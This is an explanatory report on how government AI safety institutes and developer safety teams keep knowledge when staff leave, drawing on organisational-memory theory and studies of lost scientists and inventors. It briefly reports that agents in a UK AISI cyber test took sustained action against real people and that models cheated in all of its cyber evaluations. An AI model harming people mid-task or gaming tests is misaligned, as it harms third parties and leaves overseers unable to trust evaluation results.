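# Key-person dependence and institutional memory in government AI safety bodies and developer safety teams

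## What AI safety bodies do and what their staff know

An organisation has key-person dependence when it cannot do some part of its work, or cannot do it as well, without one or a few particular people. Institutional memory is the past experience an organisation can still use, whether people, documents, software, routines or outside partners hold it. Both are ordinary concerns for any employer, but they have become pressing in AI safety, where small groups of specialists test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and a handful of employers compete for the same recruits.

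Some of these specialists work for governments. Britain opened the first AI safety institute in November 2023, after four months of building a testing team as the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took the name CAISSI in 2026. Several other countries, including Japan, France and Singapore, have set up similar bodies. These bodies test AI systems and advise on them, but do not license them. The UK institute has no regulatory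 power, and its researchers do not learn how companies train their models, according to a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Indian Express.

Other specialists work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety teams test the company's own models, build safeguards against misuse, and supply the evidence for the company's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. These teams can speak directly to the people who built the model, but they cannot offer an independent opinion because their employer also wants to sell the product.

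### One evaluation, from agreement to report

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's dangerous capabilities or safeguards before its public release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by Britain's AISI in October 2024, describes in unusual detail how the institute's staff run one. Some of it describes an ideal they were still working towards, and practice has changed since, so some details have to come from later documents.

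The UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and the US centre also works by agreement. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release of May 2026, outlines the centre's terms with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre may test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The British wish list of 2024 also included access for fine-tuning (further training on chosen tasks) and a guarantee that the company would not log the tests. A signed agreement records such terms, but not what its negotiators know about which concession a company made reluctantly or whom to call when a promised version fails to arrive.

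Staff also need a threat model, an account of who might use the system to do harm and how. If the concern is novices, for example, the test prompts should look like a novice's, and AISI suggested taking them from recorded sessions with such users. Good threat models often draw on sensitive information about hostile groups and routes to harm. The UK institute recruits some of its staff from the British intelligence agencies, according to the New York Times article in The Indian Express. The British procedure requires staff to write the threat model down, but if the file is classified, only colleagues with the right clearance can read it. In Washington, some of this knowledge is held outside the centre by the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts whom the centre convenes from several agencies.

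Test design comes next, and here documents and code hold a great deal. The UK institute listed four methods:

- automated question sets, in which a language model grades the answers against rubrics that domain experts wrote;
- agent tasks, in which the model gets tools and must, for example, find a "flag" hidden in a target computer;
- red teaming, in which experts probe the model by hand;
- uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

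Under the 2024 plan, automated tests came first. They took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A worrying or surprising result triggered one to two weeks of partly manual testing, and a serious one led to several weeks of full red teaming. It was an open question whether the automated tests might miss problems that the more intensive ones would catch.

To save time once the model arrived, staff wrote and approved the experiments and a draft of the report beforehand. These covered the risk models, methods, scoring and the kind of headline claim to expect. The tests run in Inspect, software that AISI has made public. In June 2026, AISI also released an Engineering Playbook of its evaluation methods and practices.

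Elicitation is much harder to prepare. It means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, extra tools, fine-tuning or software that lets it work through a problem in stages. If testers do this badly, the model looks safer than it is. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, cites research that found performance gains comparable to those from using five to twenty times as much training compute. The 2024 package contained guidelines for this phase but left out the final prompts and settings, because staff could find those only by working with the model. Staff can save the prompts afterwards, but it is less obvious how they would save their judgement about what to try next, or about whether a low score reflects the model or the tester.

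Testing also depends heavily on people at the company. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes roughly weekly meetings with British testers over the summer of 2025. OpenAI shared prototypes of its safeguards and built custom configurations in response to what the testers found. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions daily communication in critical phases, and concludes that sustained work lets outside teams develop "deep system expertise" and find more complex weaknesses. Both companies were publicising partnerships that reflect well on them, and neither offered measurements comparing long collaborations with short ones. Anthropic's conclusion is still plausible, and if it is right, a replacement tester starts at a disadvantage even with access to every shared document.

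At the end, research directors and outside advisers review the results, and the institute aims to report to the developer before release. The institute published findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April 2026, but it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. It also restricts information internally. In 2024 it kept a list of names for each group of staff with access to sensitive material, and it gave each company and each test a code name. These precautions are sensible, but they make institutional memory harder to preserve because fewer colleagues can take over from someone on a short list.

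The last kind of knowledge is why past decisions were made, and it is the easiest to overlook. In August 2026 the UK institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access because staff wanted to mirror the tools an attacker would have. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened the controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs such tests. A successor who inherited only the new controls might not realise that they make the tests somewhat less realistic, or know what happened under the old ones. Such reasons are easy to write down, but in this case the institute published them only after an incident.

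### Tacit knowledge, dependence, memory and capacity

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people cannot fully write down and pass on mainly by working together. One example is elicitation, which testers at Britain's AISI call "part science, part craft". In their 2025 protocol, they try to put that craft in writing. Its checklist covers baselines, pilot studies and the repair of obvious failures, and researchers report negative as well as positive results so that nobody repeats a dead end. But AISI treats the more intuitive and creative elements as "evolving norms" and leaves them to a working group and a growing community of practice. The protocol gives no figures for how far a newcomer with the checklist falls short of an experienced tester.

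Key-person dependence can arise in routine work such as writing a marking scheme. Suppose that only one chemist at an institute can write the rubrics for its automated chemistry questions and produce the expert scores that staff use to calibrate the grading model. After she leaves, the institute can still rerun her tests on new models, but it cannot write harder ones when models begin to answer everything correctly, and it may not notice when the grading model scores answers incorrectly.

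Institutional memory includes more than what current employees remember. During the 2025 collaboration, the UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. If every tester involved had resigned afterwards, much of what they had learned would have survived in the reports and among the OpenAI engineers who fixed the faults. The institute could have kept using that knowledge as long as someone knew where the reports were and OpenAI kept answering questions.

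Capacity means what a body can do, such as the number, speed and quality of its model tests and its influence on decisions. AISI reported in November 2024 that its test suites had taken thousands of hours to build and that it could now run several testing exercises at once. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. AISI's influence is visible in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham relied on a letter from the institute when he called for international guardrails in November 2026.

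A safety body can also lose capacity without losing staff. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed reports in September 2026 that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond a single Anthropic model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so the scale of the interruption is uncertain, but resignations did not cause it. If a body's output drops after a well-known employee leaves, the cause may instead be a change in access, budget or political direction.

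### Four events that news reports run together

Headlines about "turmoil" or an "exodus" at a safety body can refer to quite different things.

When a leader leaves, the tests usually keep running for a while, but the body loses the leader's standing with ministers and company executives, promises that nobody wrote down, and perhaps some of its appeal to recruits. Much of a director's work is managing these relationships. When Anthropic did not give the UK institute its Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026, the director, Henry de Zoete, explained the matter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. If the post were vacant at such a moment, a body might lose access or protection, and the damage would show up in test results only later.

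When a specialist leaves, outsiders may not notice, but one kind of test can get worse. The team loses the person's tacit skill and any unrecorded knowledge of what they had tried. Press coverage is a poor guide to the size of this loss, because a resignation's importance as a protest doesn't show how much knowledge was lost. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reported the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 through his warning about the race to superintelligence, and didn't mention what work he left behind or who took it over.

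Dissolving a team breaks up working habits and shared knowledge that no member holds alone. In 2025 a US team with expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents found two flaws in an OpenAI product and at first judged them useless to an attacker. Further analysis, which drew on both fields, showed that they were serious. If those people moved to separate departments, each would keep their own skills, but they would lose the habit of checking one another's conclusions and the shared sense of whom to ask. A company can lose these even when it truthfully announces that it has kept every member of a dissolved team.

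A change of mandate can make expertise useless even if the staff who have it stay. The UK institute's founding remit ranged from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 ministers renamed it, added a team on criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The minister, Peter Kyle, said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". He was at least partly right, since the institute's website lists research from September 2025 on whether chatbots misinform voters, a subject close to the old remit. In the United States, the centre renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to fit new directives from the commerce secretary. A mandate change threatens whatever skills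 a body stops using, and it may also drive out the people who joined to use them.

### What makes these bodies unusual

AI safety bodies are only a few years old. The UK institute (AISI) had a little over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and now, by its own account, has more than 100 technical staff, so most of them must have arrived after the first rounds of testing. Only a minority were there for the early work, and they can leave at any time. The bodies have had little opportunity to find out whether handovers work.

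Their methods also change within months. Around the start of July 2026 the UK institute showed that raising the limit on how much computing an agent can use changes its measured ability, which complicates comparisons with older results. Later that month it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. By October it had released new tools for deciding when a test has run long enough and for reading transcripts of agents' work. A specialist who leaves therefore takes knowledge that might have been out of date within a year anyway. But a manual goes out of date just as fast, and somebody has to understand the old method well enough to revise it.

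AI safety institutes compete for staff with the companies whose models they test, and those companies usually pay far more. The UK institute's staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some of those who turned down industry pay described their time at the institute to the New York Times as a "tour of duty", which implies a limited stay. When a staff member moves to a developer, the field as a whole may lose nothing, but the institute loses a tester and the developer gains someone who knows how the government tests its models. The institute has tried to protect that information since its first year.

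## Theories of how organisations remember and forget

When a tester leaves an AI safety institute, the institute loses some of what it has learned. How much it keeps depends largely on where it stored that knowledge. In 1991, the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson proposed the best-known account of where organisations store what they learn. More than 300 articles had cited it by the time of *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*, a study of how later writers used the account.

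### Where organisations keep their past

Fiedler and Welpe (2010), in *How do organizations remember?*, describe the five stores, or "retention bins", in Walsh and Ungson's scheme:

- individuals, who recollect what happened;
- culture, the members' shared ways of perceiving and thinking about problems;
- transformations, the logic by which an organisation turns inputs into outputs (at a testing institute, the steps from access to a model to a finished report);
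- structure, the roles and reporting lines that reflect what an organisation has learned about its surroundings;
- ecology, the physical workplace.

Walsh and Ungson also counted archives outside the organisation, such as the memories of former employees and the files of other bodies.

Suppose an institute's best elicitation specialist resigns. The institute loses her memory of which prompts she tried and abandoned. Her colleagues may still distrust low scores, because that habit is part of the culture, but it may fade if she was the one who always insisted on it. The test code still runs, research directors still review the results, and the secure room still has the same desks. Engineers at the developers still have the reports she sent them. Most of the stores survive, but the institute has lost the one it would need to test a model that behaves in a new way.

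Managers usually hope that routines will preserve what an organisation knows when staff leave. Levitt and March (1988), reviewing research on organisational learning, describe organisations as encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behaviour, so that the lessons persist as employees come and go. But a routine can persist even when nobody remembers the reasons for it. PA Times' *Reconsidering Institutional Memory* criticises governments for recording their decisions but rarely the context, and for replacing old regulations as if they had never existed.

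Researchers have cited the five-store scheme much more than they have tested it. Fiedler and Welpe point out that Walsh and Ungson cited no quantitative studies, and that the lack of such research had changed little in the 15 years before their own study. They surveyed 122 people from firms in German-speaking Europe, mainly in consulting, finance, cars and electrical goods. Firms with more standardised procedures had better organisational memory, and how much they wrote down and stored knowledge fully accounted for that link. This suggests that standard procedures help because they make people document things. But the finding is a correlation among commercial firms, and it doesn't show how much tacit knowledge the documents captured.

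### Transactive memory

A list of where an organisation stores knowledge doesn't explain how people find it. In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner noticed that couples share out what they have to remember. One partner might keep track of the bills and the other of relatives' birthdays, and each knows what to ask the other. He called this transactive memory, a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. For this to work, members have to learn one another's specialities, pass new information to the right person and go back to that person when they need it.

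In a hypothetical team of four that tests models for hacking ability, one member builds the simulated networks, another does elicitation, a third handles the statistics and a fourth has the security clearance to read intelligence about criminal groups. A new model fails a task that its predecessor solved. The elicitation specialist remembers that the network builder changed a setting last week and asks her about it. The builder finds a broken tool, and the statistician works out how many runs the team must repeat. They may settle the matter in ten minutes, though none of them could have done so alone.

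If the elicitation specialist leaves, the team loses his skill and also his share of the directory, such as knowing whom to ask about the network. An equally skilled replacement will not know whom to ask at first, and the other three will not know which questions to bring to him. The replacement may therefore achieve little for some months, and the team may wrongly blame him for it. A rival might therefore want to hire all four together, which would move the directory intact to the new employer and leave the old one with none of it.

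Transactive memory saves effort because members don't duplicate one another's knowledge, but this also creates key-person dependence. A team whose members all knew everything would lose no knowledge when someone resigned, but it would be far too slow for a field where each speciality takes years to learn.

Software can preserve part of the directory. Fiedler and Welpe describe Answer Garden, a system in which users narrow down their question through menus and, if they find no answer, email an expert. The expert's reply is then added to the database. After the expert leaves, colleagues can still read the old answers, but they no longer have that expert to answer new questions.

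### How a stock of knowledge shrinks

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, asked how long knowledge lasts after an organisation has gained it. Their best-known data come from the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War. Economists had usually measured a yard's experience by its cumulative output, so that a ship from three years ago counted for as much as one from last month. Argote and her colleagues allowed old experience to lose value:

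K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the stock of knowledge at the end of period t, λ (lambda) is the share of the previous stock that the organisation keeps, and q(t) is the new experience it gains during the period. If λ equals 1, the organisation forgets nothing and K is cumulative output. If λ is below 1, the organisation must keep gaining experience to maintain its stock of knowledge.

Suppose a testing team starts with 100 units of knowledge and keeps 90% of what it knows each month. These numbers are invented.

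| Months passed | No new experience | 5 new units a month | 10 new units a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| 3 | 73 | 86 | 100 |
| 12 | 28 | 64 | 100 |

Without new experience, the team loses almost three quarters of its knowledge in a year. With ten new units a month, its stock stays constant because the new units exactly replace the lost ones. In general, the stock settles at q/(1−λ), which is 100 units in the last column and 50 in the middle one. Counting cumulative output instead would give the team in the last column 220 units by the end of the year.

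The equation also shows that a pause in testing can set a team back for months even if nobody resigns. After three idle months, this team would have 73 units and would then need between six and seven months of normal work to make up half of the shortfall.

If a specialist who holds 40 of the 100 units resigns, the stock drops to 60 at once. If the remaining staff still gain ten units a month, it climbs back to about 89 within a year. But if the specialist was also the source of four of those ten units, the team gains only six a month. That just offsets the 10% of the stock lost each month, so the stock stays at 60. Much of the damage from losing a key person may therefore come from losing the future work that colleagues would have learned from, which an exit interview cannot replace.

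Argote and colleagues found that knowledge depreciated rapidly and that cumulative output significantly overstated how much of it persisted. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better shipyard data from the National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting, so the evidence for the form of the equation is stronger than the evidence for any particular value of λ. A single λ also combines several causes of forgetting, including resignations, mislaid files and outdated methods. If knowledge were held only in people's heads, in equal shares, a team that lost a quarter of its staff each year would have a monthly λ of about 0.976. Any faster decline would need a cause other than people leaving.

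### March's simulation: how newcomers can help

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) presents a simulation in which some departures increase an organisation's knowledge, whereas under the depreciation equation a departure can only do harm.

1. March creates a "reality" of 30 facts, each set at random to 1 or −1.
2. He gives 50 people random beliefs about each fact: 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means no opinion. The organisation also has a "code", its official body of beliefs, which starts with no opinion on anything.
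3. In each period, wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, that person adopts the code's opinion with probability p1. This is the speed of socialisation.
4. Meanwhile the code moves towards the beliefs of those people who are right about more facts than the code is. If k more of these people disagree with the code on some fact than agree with it, the code stays unchanged with probability (1 − p2)^k. With p2 at 0.5 and k at 3, for example, the code has an 87.5% chance of changing.

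March ran each version of the model 80 times and averaged the results. When neither the staff nor reality changes, people's beliefs and the code always become identical, mistakes included, and learning then stops because there are no differences left to learn from. Fast socialisation brings this about sooner and leaves the organisation knowing less. The organisation learns most when people adopt the code slowly and the code changes quickly, because people who still differ from the code have time to pass on what they got right.

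In each period, every person has a third probability, p3, of leaving and being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. This turnover always lowers the average person's knowledge, because knowledge grows with length of service. When socialisation is slow, turnover also lowers the code's accuracy, because people leave before they have absorbed much. When socialisation is fast (p1 at 0.9), a moderate amount of turnover raises the code's accuracy after 20 periods. March stresses that recruits know less on average than the people they replace. They improve the code because a few of them happen to be right where it is wrong, while most of what longer-serving members know is already in it.

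The case for turnover is strongest when reality changes. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping per period and set both learning rates at 0.5. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to the level of chance, because everyone had come to agree on beliefs that were no longer true. With 10% turnover per period, accuracy stayed moderate throughout.

This looks encouraging for AI safety bodies, whose methods go out of date within months and whose staff move often. But the result depends on assumptions that fit them only in part:

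- A newcomer fills each vacancy immediately. A real institute may spend months on recruitment and security clearance.
- March picks recruits at random. He notes himself that turnover would do much less good if an organisation hired people who already thought as it did, which is a real possibility when a few institutes and companies recruit from one another.
- The code changes only to match people who really are more accurate. In evaluation work, managers often can't tell who is right about a model's hidden abilities.
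- Everything worth knowing can go into the code, so the simulation has no room for tacit knowledge.
- A "period" has no fixed length, and 10% per period does not translate into 10% a year.

Later researchers relaxed some of March's assumptions. Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, let people learn directly from one another and included knowledge that no code can transmit. They report that their results qualify and extend March's conclusions. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* adds further features of real organisations to the simulation and still finds that turnover helps, but at low levels. None of these simulations supports the view that an organisation can benefit from losing its specialists quickly.

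March also noticed that, in a changing world, an individual does best by staying in an organisation where other people come and go. He expected this conflict of interest to lead employees to seek secure posts for themselves while restricting them for others.

### Carley's simulation: teams and hierarchies

Kathleen Carley's *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* (1992) simulates organisations whose memory lies with their people. The organisations face a continuous series of similar but not identical problems. Each problem is too complex for any one person to have or understand all the information, so people work on parts of it. They make decisions from their own past experience, and some of them occasionally leave. Carley simulated both teams, whose members decide together, and hierarchies, in which people pass advice up to a superior, and compared how fast and how well each learned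 at different rates of turnover.

Teams generally learned faster and better, but hierarchies suffered less from high turnover, particularly when the task was nondecomposable, meaning that its parts cannot be solved separately. Marking 500 answers to chemistry questions is decomposable, because three people can each mark a share. Judging whether a model would help a novice to make a weapon is much less decomposable, because whether a weakness in the model's chemistry matters depends on how well the model plans and what the novice can buy.

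Carley attributes the consequences of turnover to "institutionalized memory", which consists of people's separate memories and the advisory relationships between them. This suggests why the hierarchies were resilient. A manager who has received advice on hundreds of problems keeps her own experience when an adviser leaves, including her sense of how far to trust each kind of advice. In a team of equals, a departing member takes away part of the group's experience that no colleague had the chance to gain.

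The result depends on problems recurring, information being divided, people deciding from personal experience, and staff turning over. If the problems had nothing in common, experience would be of little use and losing it would hardly matter. If people could look up what their predecessors had learned, a team might lose much less. The protection that a hierarchy gives presumably weakens when the managers are the ones who leave, which seriously limits how far the result applies to bodies whose directors have short tenures.

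March and Carley reach different conclusions about newcomers mainly because their models store memory in different places. In March's simulation, the organisation's code preserves most of what the leavers knew, so replacing them loses little knowledge and may bring in new ideas. In Carley's, people take their experience with them when they leave. A testing body has work of both kinds. Its automated question sets resemble March's code, and a newcomer who challenges them could do some good. Elicitation is closer to Carley's model, so a body would do better to keep the people who do it.

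### The truck factor and the limits of backups

Software developers describe key-person dependence with a project's truck factor, or bus factor, which is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave the project unable to continue. The name comes from asking how many of them a truck would have to hit to stop the project.

Suppose a cyber evaluation requires four jobs. Ana and Ben can maintain the simulated networks, Ana and Chloe can write new tasks, Ben, Chloe and Dev can do elicitation, and Dev and Eli can calibrate the grading model. If the evaluation stops as soon as any job has nobody to do it, the truck factor is two, because losing Ana and Ben would be enough. If Eli resigns, it falls to one, because only Dev can then calibrate the grader. A published truck factor means little unless it defines what counts as stopping. Software researchers often treat a project as stalled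 only when more than half of its parts have no expert left, and by that rule the original team could lose any three people and continue.

The truck factor also leaves out how likely the departures are. If each person who holds a certain skill has a 25% chance of leaving within a year, independently of the others, a skill with one holder has a 25% chance of disappearing in that time. The chance falls to 6.25% (0.25 × 0.25) with two holders and about 1.6% with three, so backups seem very worthwhile.

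A body still needs many skills. If it has ten, each held by two people who have none of the others, the chance of losing at least one skill within a year is about 48%. The risk also grows over time if nobody trains replacements. For a skill that starts with three holders, the chance that all three have left after three years is about 19%.

The weakest assumption is that holders leave independently of each other. If there is also a 10% chance each year that something makes all the holders leave together, the chance of losing a skill with three holders becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.016, or about 11.4%, roughly seven times the earlier figure. Some of that increase occurs because each person is now more likely to leave, so the last column of the table uses a lower independent risk that keeps each person's total chance of leaving at 25%.

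| Holders of the skill | All leave, independent departures | With an added 10% chance of leaving together | Same, with each person's total risk held at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 32.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 15.6% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 11.4% | 10.4% |

Two bodies can therefore have the same turnover but very different risks. Training a fourth or fifth backup cannot reduce either body's chance of losing everyone below 10%, because that is the chance that they all leave together.

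A specialist and her backup could realistically leave together, because people who share a skill tend to have other things in common. Managers often choose layoffs by category, such as everyone in a programme or everyone still on probation, so a specialist and backup who joined a young organisation in the same month could both lose their jobs. If three researchers joined a safety team because they believed in its mission, a decision that leads one to resign in protest may well lead the others to do the same, and each resignation makes the next one easier. OpenAI lost both leaders of one safety team within days in May 2024. Poaching links departures more directly, because a rival that wants a working team has good reason to hire both the specialist and the backup, and the first recruit knows whom to recommend.

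Even if two holders' departures are initially independent, the first can make the second more likely. The remaining holder has twice the work and a stronger position in the job market, so their chance of leaving rises above the 25% used in the calculation.

A backup for a key person gives the most protection when the two would leave for different reasons. Someone in another department, on another type of contract or at a partner organisation may know the work less well than a colleague on the same team, but is also less likely to lose their job for the same reason, object to the same decision or receive the same offer.

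### Why governments forget

Scholars of public administration have usually started from the agency and its history, and many think that governments have been getting worse at remembering. Pollitt (2000) called it a paradox that public institutions seemed to be losing their memories just as information technology let them store and retrieve more than ever. This is less paradoxical than it looks, because keeping a file is different from using it. To use a file, an official has to know that it exists, suspect that it is relevant and understand it, and a larger archive can make the first two harder.

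*Bureaucracies Remember, Post-Bureaucratic Organizations Forget?* (Pollitt, 2009) examines the hypothesis that newer forms of organisation remember and learn less well than traditional bureaucracies. A traditional bureaucracy has long careers, stable departments and clerks who keep the files. Post-bureaucratic bodies rely more on networks, temporary teams and outside contractors, which makes them more flexible. AI safety institutes are close to the second type. They hire from industry for a few years at a time and share their work with companies and other agencies, and two prominent institutes changed their names and remits soon after they were founded. If Pollitt's hypothesis is right, they have given up some memory for speed and access to talent. That could still be worthwhile, since a department with lifelong careers would struggle to recruit people who know how to test a frontier model.

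The Mandarin's *Why government agencies forget* (2019) lists weaker policy, weaker services and a decline in the craft of public servants as effects of this kind of forgetting. The political scientist Alastair Stark has studied institutional amnesia in connection with public inquiries, which governments set up after disasters to learn from them. An agency can lose an inquiry's lessons, even when they are published at length, once it has reorganised and the officials who carried out the recommendations have moved on.

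Corbett, Grube and colleagues (2020) argue in *Institutional Memory as Storytelling* that scholars who find amnesia everywhere have treated memory as a single, static thing, the sum of the files and procedures. They instead see memories as stories, which live with people, change as people retell them and are spread across the many organisations involved in governing. In a shorter account for an LSE blog, they suggest that civil servants may already be better at remembering than critics presume. An agency that has lost its files on a programme may still be able to learn what went wrong from a former contractor, a regulator or a minister's old adviser.

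This picture is more hopeful for a body with high turnover, especially if its former staff stay in a small field and can still be reached. Stories are also a good way to pass on the reasons for a decision, which files tend to omit. They are less suited to recording the settings of an experiment, which must be exact, because details change in retelling. Stories also depend on people being free to tell them. When an institute restricts knowledge of a test to a short list of cleared staff, few of the informal conversations that Corbett and colleagues have in mind can legally take place.

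Some forgetting may be useful. March observes that an organisation can become so good at an inferior activity that it never gains enough experience of a better one. A testing team that has spent two years perfecting a set of exam questions has this problem when models begin to score full marks, and a new head who never worked on the questions may find it easier to drop them. But when people resign, the organisation loses useful knowledge, such as why the last shortcut failed, along with obsolete habits. A team that retires a method deliberately can record what it was for and why it stopped working, so that nobody reinvents it later.

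## Measured effects of losing experts in science, software and government

It is hard to measure what an organisation loses when an expert leaves, because experts rarely leave at random. If they resign because a project is failing, their departure can look like the cause of a decline that had already begun. Economists have avoided this problem by studying losses unrelated to how well the work was going, mainly premature deaths and one political purge. They compare the people left behind with similar people who lost no colleagues. These studies probably overstate the effect of a friendly resignation, since a colleague who has taken another job can still answer questions.

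### Co-authors of star scientists

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied American life scientists. They started with 10,349 elite researchers, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or prizes, and found 248 who had died at 67 or younger while still active in research. After reading obituaries, they dropped 136 whose deaths colleagues could have expected. The remaining 112 had died at 57 on average, after publishing about 140 papers each.

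These stars left 5,267 co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools. The economists matched nearly all of them with a control, a scientist with a similar career stage and publication record who had worked with a star who did not die. They measured output in papers, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals, and compared how it changed in the two groups. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as ageing or the growth in the number of journals.

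After a star scientist's death, the co-authors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the controls. Part of the drop came from lost joint papers, but the co-authors' output without the star also fell, by about 5%. The journal version, published by Azoulay and colleagues in 2010, gives a range of 5% to 8%. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear, and the co-authors' output never recovered. One likely reason for the delay is that they could keep using the star's last ideas for a while. Another is that a typical grant lasts three to five years, so they may not have felt the star's absence until they had to apply for a new one.

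The economists tested several explanations for the decline. Co-authors who had worked with the star recently lost slightly more than the others, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A clearer difference would be expected if co-authors had mainly lost a skilled partner. On average, the last joint paper was already nine years old when the star died. Co-authors also lost no more when the star had sat on grant review panels, which counts against the idea that they had lost a powerful patron.

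Co-authors whose own papers overlapped most with the star's topics suffered an additional drop of more than a tenth, whereas working at the same institution made no detectable difference. The losses also appeared larger when the star's work was highly cited, though this result was statistically weaker. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas, but they called the case circumstantial because they could not rule out some kinds of patronage, such as influence over journal editors.

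As a further check, the economists gave the control scientists invented dates of bereavement and found no effect, which supports the basic result. But the co-authors in the study were professors, many with their own laboratories, and the stars were in the top 5% of their profession. The economists doubted that the death of an ordinary scientist would do as much damage.

### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

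In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. By the end of 1934, the universities had lost 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians, according to Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2009). Some departments lost many scientists and others lost none, which let Waldinger compare the scientists who remained in each.

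Waldinger's published article, *Peer effects in science* (2011), covers everyone in the three subjects at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that professors became less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department, even outstanding ones. A working-paper version reports that PhD students did worse when the quality of their department fell, and that professors did worse when they lost good co-authors. *Team-specific capital and innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) cites Waldinger's estimates that losing a co-author of average quality cut a researcher's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

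A professor could therefore publish noticeably less after losing a co-author in another city, but no less after losing a brilliant colleague in the same department. This agrees with the American finding that sharing an institution made no difference. Professors in one department often work on unrelated problems, so their proximity is a poor guide to how much they need one another.

The dismissals still reduced the departments' own output. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared them with wartime bombing damage. When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. A 10% loss of buildings cut output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered from it. In an earlier version of the research, he found that the effect of losing scientists was still visible in 1980, partly because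 the departments later hired weaker scientists.

This is compatible with the null result for individual professors. A department's total output can fall even if everyone who stays works at the same rate, because it loses the papers that the dismissed scientists and the people they might have attracted would have written. According to an LSE summary of the study, research now relies more on expensive equipment, so the gap between the effects of losing people and losing buildings may be smaller today. The purge was also an extreme case, since it removed many experts at once under a government that restricted whom universities could hire to replace them.

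### Inventors who lose a collaborator

Stars are a special case, and most organisations have few of them. Jaravel and colleagues studied ordinary inventors by combining American patents with tax records from 1996 to 2012. They identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger and 14,150 surviving co-inventors. They matched each inventor who had died with a living one of the same age and with the same number of patent applications, and used the living inventors' co-inventors as the control group.

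Eight years after the death, the survivors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, a difference of about $7,000 a year. Their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down 15%. The gap opened gradually and persisted. The tax records did not give causes of death, so some of the inventors who died may have been ill long before, but the results were similar when the economists excluded those who had ever claimed for high medical expenses.

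The economists compared people with different connections to the dead inventor and found that the harm was concentrated among those who had worked with the inventor. Co-inventors at a different firm suffered much like those at the same firm. Other inventors at the dead inventor's firm suffered no harm. In firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, they even produced slightly more patents, perhaps because they gained access to the dead inventor's resources or had a better chance of promotion. People who had worked with the same co-inventors, but never with the dead inventor, were also unaffected.

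Most of the lost output was joint work. Survivors produced about 9% fewer patents over the whole period after the death, but about 3% fewer when the economists counted only patents made without the dead inventor. Survivors lost more if they had made a larger share of their patents with that person, or had worked with them longer or more recently.

Jaravel and colleagues call what the survivors lost team-specific capital, meaning skills and knowledge that are useful only within a particular collaboration. They considered whether it comes from two people being a good match from the start or from learning to work together over several projects. The evidence favoured learning, which helps to explain why a capable replacement does not restore a partnership at once. The shared knowledge is similar to transactive memory, although patents and tax returns do not record who knew what.

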